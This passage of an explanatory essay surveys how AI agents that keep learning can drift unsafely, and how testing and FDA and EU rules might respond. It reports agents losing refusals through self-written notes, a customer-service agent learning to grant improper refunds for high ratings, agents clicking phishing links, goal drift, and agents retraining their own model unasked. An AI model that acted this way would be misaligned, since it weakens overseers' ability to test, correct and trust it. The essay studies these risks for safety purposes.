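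After supervised finetuning, about as many scores had improved as worsened, so an overall safety score could have stayed level even though one individual score moved by 26 points. At its strongest setting, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions cut the average drift in two of the models from 4.68 points to 2.29. It also reversed some of the improvements, because it discourages all changes, good or bad.

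Some behaviour got worse early in training and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further from where they started. A good score late in training therefore doesn't mean that the model has returned to the state that testers examined. But these models had at most 8 billion weights, and each had only one round of training on one subject, so the experiment can't show whether drift would build up or cancel out over hundreds of rounds.

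In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own solutions. The models' rate of safe responses gradually fell over 200 training steps. A short round of safety training raised one model's rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training. Another agent that practised using a computer avoided phishing websites before its self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

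*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows that finetuning even on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, made two models easier to talk into harmful answers. It treats this as a kind of catastrophic forgetting and adapts continual learning methods to prevent it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that researchers designed those methods to protect skills, not safe behaviour. Replay, for example, would protect refusals only if the replayed examples included some.

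### Drift through notes

An agent's behavior can drift even when its weights are frozen. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with frozen weights fix software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. Without notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its notes in context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and not as rules raised refusals to only 66.9%. The study compared this agent with one that had no notes, so a long text about completing tasks might have weakened refusals regardless of the lessons in it.

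*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had memories of a user's traits, such as impatience or a dislike of spending, with agents that had neutral memories. The agents had to choose settings for a tool in a job where those traits were irrelevant. Across eight models, agents with memories of the traits chose worse settings 38% to 83% of the time, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories. The researchers had refined the scenarios to bring out this fault, so it is probably less common in everyday use.

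Agents can also save a user's mistake and rely on it in later chats. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in 1,600 tasks. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim, the agent decided what to write down, and the agent then answered neutral questions in a new chat. Those answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. Part of that gap may arise because agents save claims they already find convincing. A test with one model gives better evidence that notes matter. Editing the saved note cut failures by about 6 points in each of two agent programs, more than correcting the agent in conversation did.

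Newer models do much better on this test. In one agent program, the failure rate was 71% with GPT-5.5 and 15% with GPT-6 Sol. But a saved claim still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. In 38.8% of runs, the note also made the claim sound more authoritative than the user had. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar fault to the way memory systems shorten conversations, which can keep a user's misconception but drop the later correction.

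An agent's behavior can drift suddenly because of the notes it keeps. Shao and colleagues ran an agent through 100 simulated rounds of customer service and tested it every ten rounds. It stayed safe until round 50. Then it granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety score had fallen sharply.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that interacting on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not have made agents less safe. It also found that safety reminders gave only superficial protection to agents that change themselves.

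### Whether goals drift too

An agent that gives too many refunds may have picked up a bad habit while still trying to serve the firm. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a further change, "goal drift", in which biases that build up in memory pull an agent away from its original instructions.

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways in which an agent's goals could change. The agent might be rewarded for the wrong thing, as when a sales agent becomes more manipulative because manipulation closes deals. It might notice a conflict between two of its goals, such as being helpful and being honest, and save a general rule for resolving it. Or it might pick up a goal from another agent through a shared memory. The refund experiment is a small example of the first, but the case for the other two rests mostly on argument.

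In the LessWrong survey of AI safety researchers, eight of nine expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected that reflection to cause significant goal drift in early transformative systems. One respondent thought an agent with a single, clear goal would have less reason to revise it. Everyone who answered expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to train a model to do harm.

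An agent might even start the learning itself. According to Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from an AI security company, agents doing routine software maintenance sometimes retrained the model they ran on without being told to. An ordinary instruction to fix something can therefore lead an agent to train its own model. But Irregular had given the agents the weights, the training tools and a way to install a new version, so the result doesn't show that a deployed model would start learning without that access. The agents also used a training method that people had written, so the result isn't evidence that an ability to keep learning had emerged.

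### Inspecting and undoing what a system has learned

If the shipping firm's assistant learns by keeping notes, an auditor can search them and may find a rule about giving way when staff object. If the rule is stored in the weights instead, the auditor has to infer it from behaviour or use interpretability tools, which try to trace what a network computes. Current tools are built for networks that stay the same, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that such tools will one day check, after each batch of updates, that the mechanisms behind refusal are intact.

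Reading an agent's notes isn't always enough to spot a problem. The coding agent's notes were about fixing software, so a reader looking for dangerous content might have found nothing wrong. Some memories are also too long for a person to read, and others store a network's activations instead of text. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* suggests using software to measure drift. The software converts the current memory and a trusted record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates the distance between the lists. But deleting "never" from "never refund without a receipt" might hardly change the numbers, even though it reverses the rule.

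Notes are also easier to correct than weights. Someone can delete a single note, although the agent may write it again if the original records survive. Developers have no reliable way to remove a single lesson from a network's weights. A developer who saved last month's weights can restore them exactly, but this also discards everything useful the model has learned since. With dated notes, the firm could remove only the entries written after the bad refund, though neither method would recover the money.

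Text also has a disadvantage. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an agent can copy a file of notes to other agents much more easily than it can copy a model's weights, so a bad rule or goal could spread faster.

### Testing how a system changes

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the path a system takes as it learns, as well as its behaviour at release. They want to know which kinds of behaviour a system could develop, how likely each is, and where a particular deployed copy is heading. Their method has roughly four steps:

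1. Testers run many copies through long periods of simulated work. Some tasks follow a script, some involve simulated users who react to the system, and some are chosen by the system itself.
2. At intervals, the testers pause each copy's learning and measure what it can do and how it tends to behave.
3. They use these records to train a monitor that predicts a copy's future test results from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive.
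4. After release, the monitor watches real copies, and the developer pauses or reverses learning if a forecast looks bad or becomes too uncertain.

This could have caught the shipping firm's problem if the testers had thought to simulate staff who argue with refusals. It is hard to invent a realistic six months of work, in which each event depends on earlier ones.

Small differences might also grow until forecasting becomes impossible. Suppose two copies differ slightly, and each update multiplies the difference by 1.1. After 50 updates, the difference is 117 times as large. If each update multiplies it by 0.9 instead, only 0.5% of it remains. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend "contractive" update rules, which shrink differences. But learning something useful also makes a copy differ from one that hasn't learned it. If each update shrinks that difference by 10%, a lesson that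 came up only once would almost disappear after 50 updates, so a system that is very easy to forecast may be poor at continual learning.

Another difficulty is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into whichever one its early experience favours. If one work history in 1,000 leads to a dangerous pattern, a test of 100 simulated histories has about a 90% chance of missing it. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how common either problem is, and suggest finding out by testing today's systems with memory. They also suggest limiting how much a system can learn before someone checks it again.

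Training a model to behave well raises a similar problem. In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan, who led the handwritten-character experiments on in-context learning, points out that many alignment methods assume a single, static base model. In one such method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. The developer normally does this near the end of training, so there is little later training to undo it. If the model keeps learning after deployment, anything it learns could weaken the safety training. The second network may also have to judge kinds of answers that people never compared.

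Chan connects this problem with catastrophic forgetting and with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's picture of beliefs as a web, in which changing one can require changing others. For example, an assistant that learns that the port office never checks a certain box might also change what it counts as an honest declaration. Developers might remedy this by adding a little alignment training to every update. The results from Elcock and colleagues suggest that they would then have to check many kinds of behaviour each time, not only refusals.

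### The argument for leaving learning out

If testing can't keep up, developers could decide not to build systems that keep learning. Dario Amodei tentatively raised this possibility in an interview with Ross Douthat in February 2026. He said that fixed weights have made alignment easier because every copy is the same model, and that leaving out continual learning might be one way to make AI safe. He doubted that continual learning was necessary, and thought an international agreement to avoid one path of development was conceivable. But in the same month he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

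Behdin and colleagues argue that fixed policies are not safer, because as the world changes, a fixed policy either becomes unsafe or needs people to step in, which carries its own risks. For instance, a fixed fraud filter will let through a scam invented after its release, however well it did in testing. They add that a system that keeps learning might adapt to new safety rules without a developer having to train a new model.

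Behdin and colleagues are right that a fixed policy can become unsafe. But when people update it themselves, they can test the new fixed version before anyone uses it. Cursor does this with Composer about every five hours. Behdin and colleagues themselves advise developers to monitor a learning system constantly, as Lyft did with its switchback experiments, and to keep a fallback policy in case the system misbehaves. If the fallback is a fixed policy, it has to be safe enough to take over.

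*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers a compromise in which companies let agents change freely only inside the laboratory and release tested snapshots of them. This would sacrifice some learning so that testers could examine each released version. Companies might abandon the compromise if competitors released agents that kept changing and did the work much better.

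A rule against changing weights would also miss much of the problem, since the coding agent that stopped refusing harmful requests had frozen weights. A rule against lasting notes would cover that agent, but it would ban memory features that many products already have. It could also reduce safety by removing readable memories that monitors can check.

### Rules for systems that change

Medical regulators already have a procedure for software that changes after approval. In the United States, a company usually needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, the law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. In the plan, the company describes each change it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits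 and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A plan can include automatic updates, and it should state whether every device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital or patient. For example, a company might get permission to retrain a tumour detector for new brands of scanner, as long as each version still finds 95% of the tumours in a set of images kept for testing. The company couldn't use that plan to make the detector diagnose a different disease.

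The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. If these systems keep learning after release, Article 15 requires their providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the systems later learn from. For example, if a hiring system rejects everyone from one college, its new data will include no examples of those applicants succeeding in the job, so nothing in that data will correct the mistake.

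Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and to pass another after any "substantial modification". Changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to extend the deadlines. The European Commission had proposed final dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

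Both systems work best when a company can predict what will change. A maker of tumour detectors can list the scanners it expects to support, but the developer of an office assistant can't predict what the assistant will learn from a port office the developer has never dealt with. The assistant also probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the AI Act, so neither article would apply to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests rules that don't depend on predicting each change. Developers could keep detailed records of what a system learns, and test it again whenever its behaviour drifts too far from that of the version that passed. The limit on drift would have to apply to each kind of behaviour separately. In the experiments by Elcock and colleagues, a five-point limit on average drift would have allowed the supervised finetuning that moved one score by 26 points.
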